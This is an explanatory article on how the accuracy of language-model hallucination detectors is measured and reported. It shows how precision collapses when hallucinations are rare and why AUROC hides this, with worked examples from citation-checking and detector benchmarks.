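# Reporting the accuracy of hallucination detectors when hallucinations are rare

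## What does a hallucination detector produce, and how is it scored?

A large language model writes by choosing one likely word-fragment after another, and the result can be fluent but wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support. A hallucination detector is software that takes in the text, and sometimes also the internal workings of the model that wrote it (the generator), and returns a score for how likely the text is to be hallucinated. Some detectors return only yes or no. The system might then send a flagged answer to a person for checking, or withhold it.

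Researchers nearly always report an accuracy figure when they publish a new hallucination detector. That figure depends on what counted as a hallucination, how much text the detector judged at a time, who labelled the test answers, and where the cut-off between "fine" and "suspect" was set.

### What counts, and what gets checked

An answer can be a hallucination under one half of the definition but not the other. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with the real world or invents things, from faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from the prompt, the supplied context or logic. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives.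 It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. That is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so a labeller who checks against the passage will mark it as a hallucination and a labeller who checks against the world will not. The labeller's choice therefore determines whether a detector that passes the answer is scored as correct.

A detector can judge single tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), spans such as a name or a date, individual claims, or the whole answer. If a ten-sentence answer contains one invented date, the answer as a whole is hallucinated, but nine of its sentences are fine. So the base rate, the share of checked items that are hallucinated, depends on the unit being judged, even for the same text.

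Scores for small units of text are easy to convert into scores for larger ones. For example, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), score every token and give each name, date or citation the highest score among its tokens. A verdict on a whole answer can't be converted into sentence scores, because it doesn't show which sentence is at fault. In *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences. Most published scores are for whole answers, as are the worked examples below.

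### The main kinds of detector

A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to mark text as hallucinated or not. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. Agreement methods put the same question to the generator several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer contains hallucinations, usually with a source document to check it against.

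Other scores take little compute and are based on the generator's own word probabilities. One example is perplexity, which is high when the generator assigned low probability to the words it produced.

Judges and agreement methods can work from text alone, so they suit commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. Probes need access to the generator's activations, but they add almost no computation because they run while the generator is writing.

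### Where the labels come from

Scoring a detector requires test answers already labelled as hallucinated or correct, and careful human labelling is slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ from answers that models wrote using supplied documents, some of them very long. They trained 18 annotators, who labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. In the first round, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then dropped the weakest annotators, and in a second round three people labelled each remaining sample. Each answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences.

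Even after training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, which is why the study collected so many votes.

A cheaper way to label the data is to use a language model. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, then audited its labels. They matched a human's in 84% of 50 cases. On passages where the researchers had planted known errors, the model caught 729 of 904 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. These results are respectable but typical of a middling detector, so any detector scored against such labels is scored partly on its agreement with another fallible checker.

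This can inflate a score badly when the checker and the detector resemble each other. Chen and colleagues labelled TRIVIA+ a second time with an LLM judge, whose labels were 74.9% accurate against the human ones. They then tested a detector that used the judge's prompt plus three examples. Its F1 (a combined measure, defined below) was 0.929 against the judge's labels and 0.692 against the human labels.

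### From a score to a flag

A detector's score becomes a decision once someone sets a threshold. For example, the tool described in OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documentation checks text against a customer's reference documents, returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and flags the text when the confidence reaches a configured minimum. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7, raising the threshold towards 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors.

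Each threshold produces its own pair of error rates, known as the operating point. A yes/no judge has only one operating point, while a detector that outputs a score can have many. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat thresholding as part of what a benchmark measures and ask researchers to publish how they calibrated the threshold. *HalluScan* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold for its F1 score on a separate validation split, so the test answers don't affect the choice.

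The running example is an invented detector that labels each of 1,000 answers as hallucinated or not. Of these answers, 500 are hallucinated and 500 are correct.

| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

So the detector catches 400 hallucinations, misses 100, raises 50 false alarms and correctly passes 450 answers. All the basic measures are calculated from these four counts.

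| Measure | Question it answers | Example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of hallucinated answers did it flag? | 400 / 500 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | What share of correct answers did it flag? | 50 / 500 = 0.10 |
| Precision | What share of the flags were right? | 400 / 450 = 0.889 |
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts were right? | 850 / 1,000 = 0.85 |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 0.842 |

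The harmonic mean sits closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average does:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.889 \times 0.80}{0.889 + 0.80} = 0.842$$

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one column of the first table. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on how common hallucinated answers are in the test set. When they are rare, precision can be low even if the detector catches all of them. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews, a detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 hallucinated ones, so its precision was about 7%.

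A detector can also score high on one measure and low on others on the same test set. The question-answering part of the RAGTruth benchmark consists of answers that models wrote from web passages. Chen and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT, an agreement method, on these answers with GPT-4-mini as the underlying model. Recall was 0.938, but precision was 0.209, F1 was 0.342 and accuracy was 0.358.

Precision, recall and accuracy together are enough to reconstruct the table. Out of every 100 test answers, about 18 must have been hallucinated. The detector flagged about 80, of which roughly 17 were real hallucinations and 63 were false alarms. It flagged around three quarters of the correct answers, and its high recall came mostly from flagging so many answers. Chen and colleagues describe this part of RAGTruth as 29.1% hallucinated, but their scores imply about 18% in the portion they tested on,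 so the base rate in a benchmark's description isn't necessarily the rate in the data used for scoring.

### What a current report looks like

Few reports allow that kind of reconstruction. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. It presents a benchmark built to end the habit of testing each new detector on different models and questions. The benchmark compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summarising, mathematics, code, tool use and more. Four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families generated the answers, and the benchmark also includes results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on seven of the datasets.

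In every case, a generator answers the question. GPT-4o-mini then compares the answer with the reference answers, and with known wrong answers where the dataset has them, and labels it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers drop the abstentions and split the remaining answers 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Every detector scores the same test answers.

The main results table reports one measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. On the percentage scale that Li and colleagues use, random guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100. With Llama-3.2-3B as generator, a probe called MIND averaged 75.45 across the datasets and another, CCS, averaged 56.67. Methods that use only text averaged 66.07, those that use word probabilities 66.47, and those that read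 internal states 65.91. No family of methods scored best in every case, and more access to the model did not reliably improve the score.

This is careful work by the standards of the field. The shared answers and labels remove a lot of noise from the comparison. Li and colleagues also report that scoring 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and about 440 seconds with SelfCheckGPT, because SelfCheckGPT needs five extra answers to each question. They give confidence intervals for some results, which show that some of the scores carry almost no information. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems with only 33 test examples, one SelfCheckGPT variant scored 52.61, with an interval from 30.87 to 76.09.

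Two details of the set-up make some of the detectors look better than they otherwise would. The researchers trained MIND and several other probes on the training portion of each dataset and tested them on the test portion of the same dataset, while perplexity and the agreement methods had no training. They also used the test set to choose the direction of each score. If a detector tended to give lower scores to hallucinated answers, they reversed its scale before reporting the AUROC, so none of the reported AUROCs is below 50. Someone using the detector on new answers would have no labels to show that its scale needs reversing.

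The bigger difficulty is that this report doesn't give enough information to fill in the two-by-two table. It gives no share of hallucinated answers for any dataset, and no threshold, precision or recall for any detector. An appendix names two more measures, average precision and the false positive rate at 95% recall, but the results tables include neither.

OpenAI's documentation is much less substantial as research but more useful on this point, because it states that exactly 150 of its 300 test statements are hallucinated. For the default model, it gives an AUROC of 0.876 and a precision of 0.806 at a recall of 0.80. At that recall, the detector catches 120 hallucinations and raises about 29 false alarms among the other 150 statements, a false positive rate of roughly 0.19. Because the documentation gives the proportion of hallucinations, readers can question whether half of all statements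 in real use would be hallucinated.

Some other recent reports combine AUROC with measures that depend on a threshold. *HalluScan* uses AUROC as its primary measure and adds precision, recall and F1. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses AUROC, accuracy at a fixed threshold, and F1. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which covers models that describe medical images, the researchers acknowledge that clinical use requires a fixed operating point. They argue that their best detector is "likely" to have acceptable precision at 80% recall because its AUROC is above 79 on every model. That inference also requires a base rate, because precision depends on how common hallucinations are.

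Li and colleagues caution that their benchmark does not certify any detector for high-stakes use without further validation and calibration. A hospital or law firm that wanted to use MIND to check its chatbot's answers would still need to find out how often the chatbot hallucinates, what score should trigger a flag, and how many flags would be false alarms. It would also need to ask whether MIND's result of 75.45 holds for other topics and generators, how often GPT-4o-mini mislabelled the test answers, and whether flagging the longest answers would have done about as well.

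## Why does the same detector raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare?

To predict what share of its flags will be false alarms, a hospital needs to know the base rate, π, as well as the detector's recall and false positive rate. The base rate depends on the chatbot and on what people ask it. If the base rate falls far enough, a detector whose flags were mostly right can start raising mostly false alarms, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

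### The arithmetic

Suppose a detector checks *N* answers. Of these, π*N* are hallucinated, and it flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other (1 − π)*N* are correct, and it flags a share of those equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the number of hallucinated answers flagged, divided by all the flags. *N* cancels, which leaves:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

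This is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. Here is the example detector, with recall 0.80 and false positive rate 0.10, on 1,000 answers at four base rates:

| Base rate | Hallucinated answers | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per true catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.889 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 0.471 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 0.140 | 6.1 |
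| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 0.075 | 12.4 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of false alarms only doubles, as the number of correct answers does, while the number of hallucinations the detector catches falls fifty-fold.

The same formula is easier to use as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{true catches}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

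The example detector's recall is 8 times its false positive rate. At a base rate of 2%, there is one hallucinated answer for every 49 correct ones, so the detector catches 8 hallucinations for every 49 false alarms. Most of its flags are right only when more than one answer in nine is hallucinated.

At a 2% hallucination rate, better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector caught all 20 hallucinations, precision would rise from 0.140 to 0.169. If it instead kept its recall of 0.80 and cut the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.01, precision would rise to 0.62.

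OpenAI's published precision of 0.806 comes from a test set in which half the statements are hallucinated. If only 2% were hallucinated, precision would be about 0.08 with the same recall and false positive rate.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. When 2% of answers are hallucinated, the example detector gets 16 hallucinated answers and 882 correct ones right out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.898. A detector that never flags anything gets 980 right, an accuracy of 0.98. Because 98% of the answers are correct, accuracy at this base rate mostly measures how rarely the detector flags an answer.

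### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists knew about this problem before language models existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test should yield more correct decisions than a clinician would get from the base rate alone. At a 2% hallucination rate, the example detector doesn't meet that standard.

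*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) described the underlying mistake as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the particular case. Bar-Hillel's 1977 technical report of the same title opens with a well-known example, adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was green. In tests, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was green?

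Among 147 people in three studies, 80% was both the median and the most common answer. The right answer is 41%. The witness is in effect a detector of green cabs, with recall 0.80 and false positive rate 0.20, and the base rate is 0.15:

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} = 0.41$$

Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant, not because they can't combine two pieces of evidence. In the cab problem, a fact about all the cabs in the city seems to have no bearing on one particular cab. Readers of a detector's test report are in a similar position, because the report describes the detector at length but doesn't say how often hallucinations occur when the detector is in use.

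Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a system that detects every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. At 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, the site gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

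Axelsson acknowledged that the estimates of intrusion frequency were guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. When a system looks for something very rare, its false alarm rate limits how useful it can be. Axelsson then compared the required false alarm rate with published tests of real systems, and several had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. No one had yet run experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and other plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. More than half of the example detector's alarms are false at every base rate below 11%.

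### Citation checkers at a base rate of 2%

Language models invent references, and some end up in published papers. The company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Conferences have begun to screen submissions automatically. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries to test the screening tools.

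Of these entries, 1,036 are real references, mostly to papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 are hallucinated in 14 ways, from an invented conference to a title with one word changed. The researchers made most of them by altering real entries. They also had language models invent some, wrote others by hand to get past particular checks, and took 108 from real cases.

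The main comparison uses a public portion of 1,119 entries, 606 of them hallucinated, so the base rate is 54.2%. Kim and colleagues tested 12 language models with a prompt and no tools, plus a simple program that checks only whether an entry's DOI (the permanent identifier many publications have) leads anywhere. False positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the DOI checker to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers then calculated each tool's precision at a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference. The last column below is calculated from their rates.

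| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the test set | Precision at 2% | False alarms per true catch at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 16.3% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 10.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.893 | 10.4% | 8.6 |
| DOI checker | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 9.4% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 4.0% | 24 |
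| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.896 | 0.623 | 0.739 | 2.9% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 2.6% | 38 |

On these figures, in a paper whose 50 references are all genuine, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag two or three references and DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag 35.

On the test set, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.727 against 0.627, because more than half the entries are hallucinated and a tool that flags nearly everything is right more often than not. Flagging every entry would give an F1 of about 0.703, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's. If only 2% of entries were hallucinated, the same recall and false positive rates would give an F1 of about 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At that rate, a conference that chose between them by published F1 would pick the worse screening tool.

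A low false positive rate isn't enough for high precision either. The DOI checker has the lowest false positive rate in the group, but it catches so few hallucinations that both Claude models have higher precision. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, which is about 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At a base rate of 2%, a reference that DeepSeek-V3.2 flags has only a 2.6% chance of being hallucinated, so the flag is nearly useless. The ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, so the tools rank in the same order of precision at every base rate, as long as their error rates don't change.

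Access to databases raised the false positive rate of some detectors. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look references up in several bibliographic databases, its recall rose to 0.967, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478. Sonnet 4.6 started with a much lower false positive rate, which rose to 0.431 when it had access to a checking tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one source had no record of it, even though every database lacks some real papers.

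The researchers isolated this effect with a fixed rule and no language model. Flagging a reference when any of three databases lacked it gave a recall of 0.835 and a false positive rate of 0.729. Flagging it only when all three lacked it reduced recall to 0.251 and the false positive rate to 0.049. At a base rate of 2%, the stricter rule has about four times the precision, but it misses three-quarters of the hallucinations, mainly because many hallucinated references are real papers with altered details.

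Kim and colleagues also tested their own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, which would have a precision of 24.8% at 2% prevalence. When they sent the cases it couldn't settle to a language model with database access, the combination reached a recall of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037, which would give about 35% precision at the same prevalence. They developed the checker alongside the benchmark and present both results as upper bounds.

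The 2% rate may well be too high. The researchers say that published evidence supports only a rough estimate, because audits count affected papers, while the formula uses the share of references that are hallucinated. GPTZero reported about 100 hallucinated citations in the NeurIPS papers, which is roughly 0.05% of all references if each paper has 40 on average (an assumption). The audit surely missed some, but at a rate of 0.05%, only about one in 340 of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct.

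The base rate also depends on how hallucination is defined. Four of the 14 types of hallucination in HALLMARK are real papers cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference, and these make up 26% of the hallucinated entries in the main comparison. Under the instructions for area chairs at ICML 2026, another large conference, a reference is hallucinated only if no document with even a roughly similar title exists. A rule like that lowers the number of hallucinations and turns some correct flags into false alarms. When Kim and colleagues rescored 20 tool configurations on a second test set, counting a flag on any of the four types as a false alarm, 16 changed rank.

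### A direct measurement, from financial markets

The precision figures at 2% are calculations, since nobody ran the tools on a real stream of references and checked every flag. Such checks are rare because someone has to determine whether each flag is correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measures one detector's precision on three sets of items with very different base rates, in a case where the truth was known. The detector looks for market events and has nothing to do with hallucinations or language models, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of any hallucination detector.

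The detector flags a time window when the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on a US share index) moves sharply within two minutes. The researchers wanted to find when official economic news came out, and they compared the flags with the official release dates.

| Windows scanned | Number | Base rate | Real events flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 1.000 |
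| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 200 | 82% | 111 | 11 | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 109 | 487 | 0.183 |

The detector's precision on the third set was 0.183, compared with the roughly 0.955 you would expect from the first two sets if precision were a fixed property of the detector. The formula gives 0.177 when it uses the third set's base rate and recall, and a false positive rate of 0.361 that Huang and colleagues worked out from the detector's design.

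The 0.361 came from a bug. The detector compared a two-minute price move with the typical size of a one-second move without correcting for the difference in time, so it flagged about a third of ordinary windows. The Federal Reserve calendar hid the bug because every window there contained a real event, so the detector would have had perfect precision even if it had flagged everything.

In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared the faulty detector with a corrected one whose threshold was nominally about as strict. The false positive rate was 0.361 for the faulty detector and 0.0027 for the corrected one. When 2% of the windows contained real events, precision was 0.053 for the faulty detector and 0.882 for the corrected one.

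A balanced test set can hide a large difference in precision between detectors. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of hallucinations, but one wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs and the other flags 5%. When half of all outputs are hallucinations, their precisions are 0.988 and 0.941. When only 2% are, their precisions fall to 0.62 and 0.25, so three quarters of the second detector's alarms are false.

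### Do recall and the false positive rate carry over?

All of these calculations take a recall and a false positive rate from one setting and use them in another. Huang and colleagues state that these two rates transfer between settings and that precision does not. Their counts only partly support this, because the detector caught 90% of the real events on the Federal Reserve calendar but about 68% on first Fridays and 66% in the third set. With the 90% recall, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 0.23 for the third set. That is much closer to the actual 0.183 than 0.955 is, but still about a quarter too high.

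For language models the rates are much less stable, and Kim and colleagues measured the movement in several ways.

The false positive rate depended partly on the wording of the prompt. On a sample of 150 entries, GPT-5.1 had a false positive rate of 0.580 with the standard prompt and 0.212 with a shorter version of the same instructions, but its recall also fell, from 0.914 to 0.720. When the prompt encouraged Sonnet 4.6 to answer "uncertain", its false positive rate fell from 0.121 to 0.015 and its recall from 0.909 to 0.667. The ranking of the models barely changed.

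Newer papers had a larger effect. Most of the tested models were trained on text that predates many papers from 2024 and 2025, and they tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 0.411 on papers from 2021–2023 to 0.759 on papers from 2024–2025, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.146 to 0.763. At a 2% base rate, that would cut Llama 4 Maverick's precision from about 8% to about 2.5%, even though its recall rose. The rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, but Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out that these Claude models had seen the newer papers in training.

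All 11 models tested flagged nearly every genuine biomedical reference dated 2026, with false positive rates from 0.948 to 1.000. In 89% of those false alarms, the model's stated reason was that the date was in the future or beyond its training data. Conferences that screen this year's submissions have to check this kind of reference.

The rates also changed when the researchers ran Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026 and again in September with the same prompt, entries and settings. Opus 4.7's recall rose from 0.752 to 0.906 and its false positive rate from 0.072 to 0.154. Its F1 on the test set improved from 0.830 to 0.890, but its precision at a 2% base rate would have fallen from about 17.6% to 10.7%, or from fewer than five false alarms per hallucination caught to roughly eight. Its precision would have been higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the May figures, but it is lower on the September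 figures. So the claim that the tools rank in the same order at every base rate holds only for one version of each tool on one kind of reference.

The formula is arithmetic, so any error in a precision forecast comes from its inputs. A false positive rate measured on old papers with last spring's version of a model is a poor input for a forecast about today's submissions.

### When low precision is good enough

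A detector with 14% precision can still be useful. At a base rate of 2%, the example detector flags 114 of 1,000 answers, and a person who reads those 114 finds 16 of the 20 hallucinations. They read about 7 answers for each hallucination they find, compared with 50 if they picked answers at random. Checking the flagged answers is worthwhile if catching one hallucination justifies reading more than about seven answers.

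A fabricated reference takes a minute or two to look up, so a dozen false alarms waste little of an author's time when checking a bibliography before submission. A wrong drug dose in a hospital's chatbot could do enough harm to justify reading far more than seven answers to find one. Kim and colleagues similarly favour tools with a low false positive rate where people have little time for review. They favour high recall, and name DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option, where a miss would have very serious consequences or a later human check filters out the false alarms.

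That last suggestion looks doubtful at a 2% base rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag 71% of all references and still miss 9% of the hallucinated ones, so a reviewer might as well read everything. Sonnet 4.6 with its checking tool is a better candidate because it would flag about 44% of references and miss about 1% of the hallucinated ones. Comparing a high-recall detector's precision with the base rate shows whether it saves enough reading to be worthwhile.

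These calculations assume that the reviewer checks the hundredth flag as carefully as the first, but the plant operators in Axelsson's article suggest otherwise. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes a policy between the two.

The tradeoff changes when nobody reviews the flags. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag on a reference is an accusation against a named author, and they recommend treating it as a reason to check the reference, never as a finding. If a chatbot's operator set the example detector to withhold every flagged answer automatically, at a base rate of 2% it would block 98 correct answers to stop 16 hallucinated ones, and it would let 4 other hallucinated answers through.

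## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

Most reports summarise a detector by its AUROC. AUROC depends only on recall and the false positive rate, so the base rate doesn't affect it. It is useful for comparing how well detectors rank answers, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many of a detector's flags will be false.

### The curve and the area under it

A detector that scores each answer can flag those that score above a threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing, so recall and the false positive rate are both 0. As the threshold falls, recall rises each time it passes a hallucinated answer, and the false positive rate rises each time it passes a correct one. When the threshold is below every score, the detector flags everything and both rates are 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false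 positive rate at each threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

Suppose a detector scores seven answers:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | hallucinated | correct | hallucinated | correct | hallucinated | correct | correct |

Pairing each of the three hallucinated answers with each of the four correct ones gives 12 pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in 9 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The area under the curve is also 0.75, because each hallucinated answer adds a strip one third high and as wide as the share of correct answers that score below that answer.

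Adding nine copies of each correct answer lowers the base rate from 43% to 7%, but the hallucinated answer that scored 0.7 still ranks above three quarters of the correct answers, and the AUROC is still 0.75. Recall is calculated only from the hallucinated answers and the false positive rate only from the correct ones, so the groups' relative size does not affect the AUROC.

### Equal AUROC, unequal precision

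For a yes/no detector, the AUROC follows directly from the pairs. The hallucinated answer wins the comparison if the detector flags it and passes the correct one. If both get the same verdict, the pair is a tie and counts as half. Adding these up gives:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}{2}$$

The example detector, with recall 0.80 and false positive rate 0.10, has an AUROC of 0.85. So does a stricter detector with recall 0.72 and false positive rate 0.02. At a base rate of 2%, the example detector's precision is 14%. The stricter one flags about 14 hallucinated and 20 correct answers out of 1,000, so its precision is 42%.

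In the citation test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 both have a calculated AUROC of 0.713. But if 2% of references were hallucinated, GPT-5.1 would raise nearly five times as many false alarms as Gemini 2.5 Pro for each hallucinated reference it caught.

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its AUROC is close to 1. In *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to choosing accuracy measures for medical image analysis, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) describe a test that finds 10 of 11 diseased patients and wrongly flags 100 of 10,100 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy, which equals AUROC for a yes/no detector, is 0.95. Its precision is 0.09, so if this were breast cancer screening, more than 90% of the biopsies would be unnecessary. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) has a similar example in which recall is 0.99, the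 false positive rate is 0.01, the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and precision is again about 0.09.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 1. At a 2% base rate, most of a detector's flags are correct only if its recall is more than 49 times its false positive rate. Since recall can't exceed 1, the false positive rate has to be below about 2%. At higher false positive rates, most flags are wrong, but that range contributes nearly all of the AUROC.

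Partial AUROC addresses this by measuring only the area up to a chosen false positive rate. With a cap of 0.02, dividing the area by the width of the strip gives the average recall within it. That is 0.36 for the stricter detector, 0.08 for the example detector and 0.01 for random guessing. (To reach a false positive rate below its usual one, a yes/no detector's user can act on a random share of its flags.)

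Partial AUROC has two practical drawbacks. First, researchers have to choose both the cap on the false positive rate and the scaling. Some report the raw area, which can't exceed 0.02 here, while others rescale it so that random guessing gets 0.5. Second, it depends on very few correct statements. OpenAI's test set has 150, so the part of the curve below a false positive rate of 0.02 depends on the three with the highest scores.

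### Average precision and its floor

Average precision is the more common alternative. To calculate it, we rank the answers by score and, for each hallucinated answer, find the share of answers from the top of the list up to and including that one that are hallucinated. Average precision is the mean of those shares. In the list of seven answers, the shares are 1 of 1, 2 of 3 and 3 of 5, so the average precision is 0.76. With the nine extra copies of each correct answer, the shares become 1 of 1, 2 of 12 and 3 of 23, and average precision falls to 0.43, although the AUROC hasn't changed.

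If a detector's scores are random, any stretch of its ranking should contain hallucinated answers at the base rate, so its expected average precision is the base rate. This chance level varies with the data set's base rate, while for AUROC it is always 0.5.

At a 2% base rate, average precision is 0.12 for the example detector and 0.31 for the stricter one, although both are yes/no detectors with the same AUROC. On a balanced test set, where half of the answers are hallucinated, the figures are 0.81 and 0.84. Average precision on a balanced set therefore doesn't show much about how detectors perform when hallucinations are rare. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend average precision for test sets whose class proportions match those of the population of interest.

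Software packages also calculate the area under the precision-recall curve in different ways. Two neighbouring points on a ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, but on a precision-recall plot a straight line may pass through points that no detector can reach (*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, 2026). At a 2% base rate, the example detector has a precision of 0.14 at recall 0.80, and flagging everything has a precision of 0.02 at recall 1. A straight line between these points gives a precision of 0.08 at recall 0.90. To reach that recall, the user would have to flag half of the remaining answers at random, and precision would be 0.03.

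### Rare tokens with an AUROC of 0.90

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination starts. They had SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answer questions from PsiloQA, a data set in which hallucinated spans are labeled. In their test set, 265 of the 10,985 tokens are the first token of a hallucinated span, a base rate of 2.4%.

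They trained several detectors on the generator's internal activations. One is a small neural network that judges each token separately. Another, BERT-CRF, reads the whole sequence and enforces rules about the order of the labels.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Recall at its threshold | Precision at its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
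| Random guessing | 0.5 | 0.024 | | |

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the small network finds about 103 of the 265 onset tokens at its chosen threshold and raises roughly 220 false alarms. It wrongly flags only about 2% of the other tokens, but there are 10,720 of them. BERT-CRF finds about 61 onset tokens and raises about 50 false alarms.

Both detectors do better than chance, with average precision around 14 or 15 times the floor. The two measures rank the detectors differently, but the gaps are small and the results come from a single training run.

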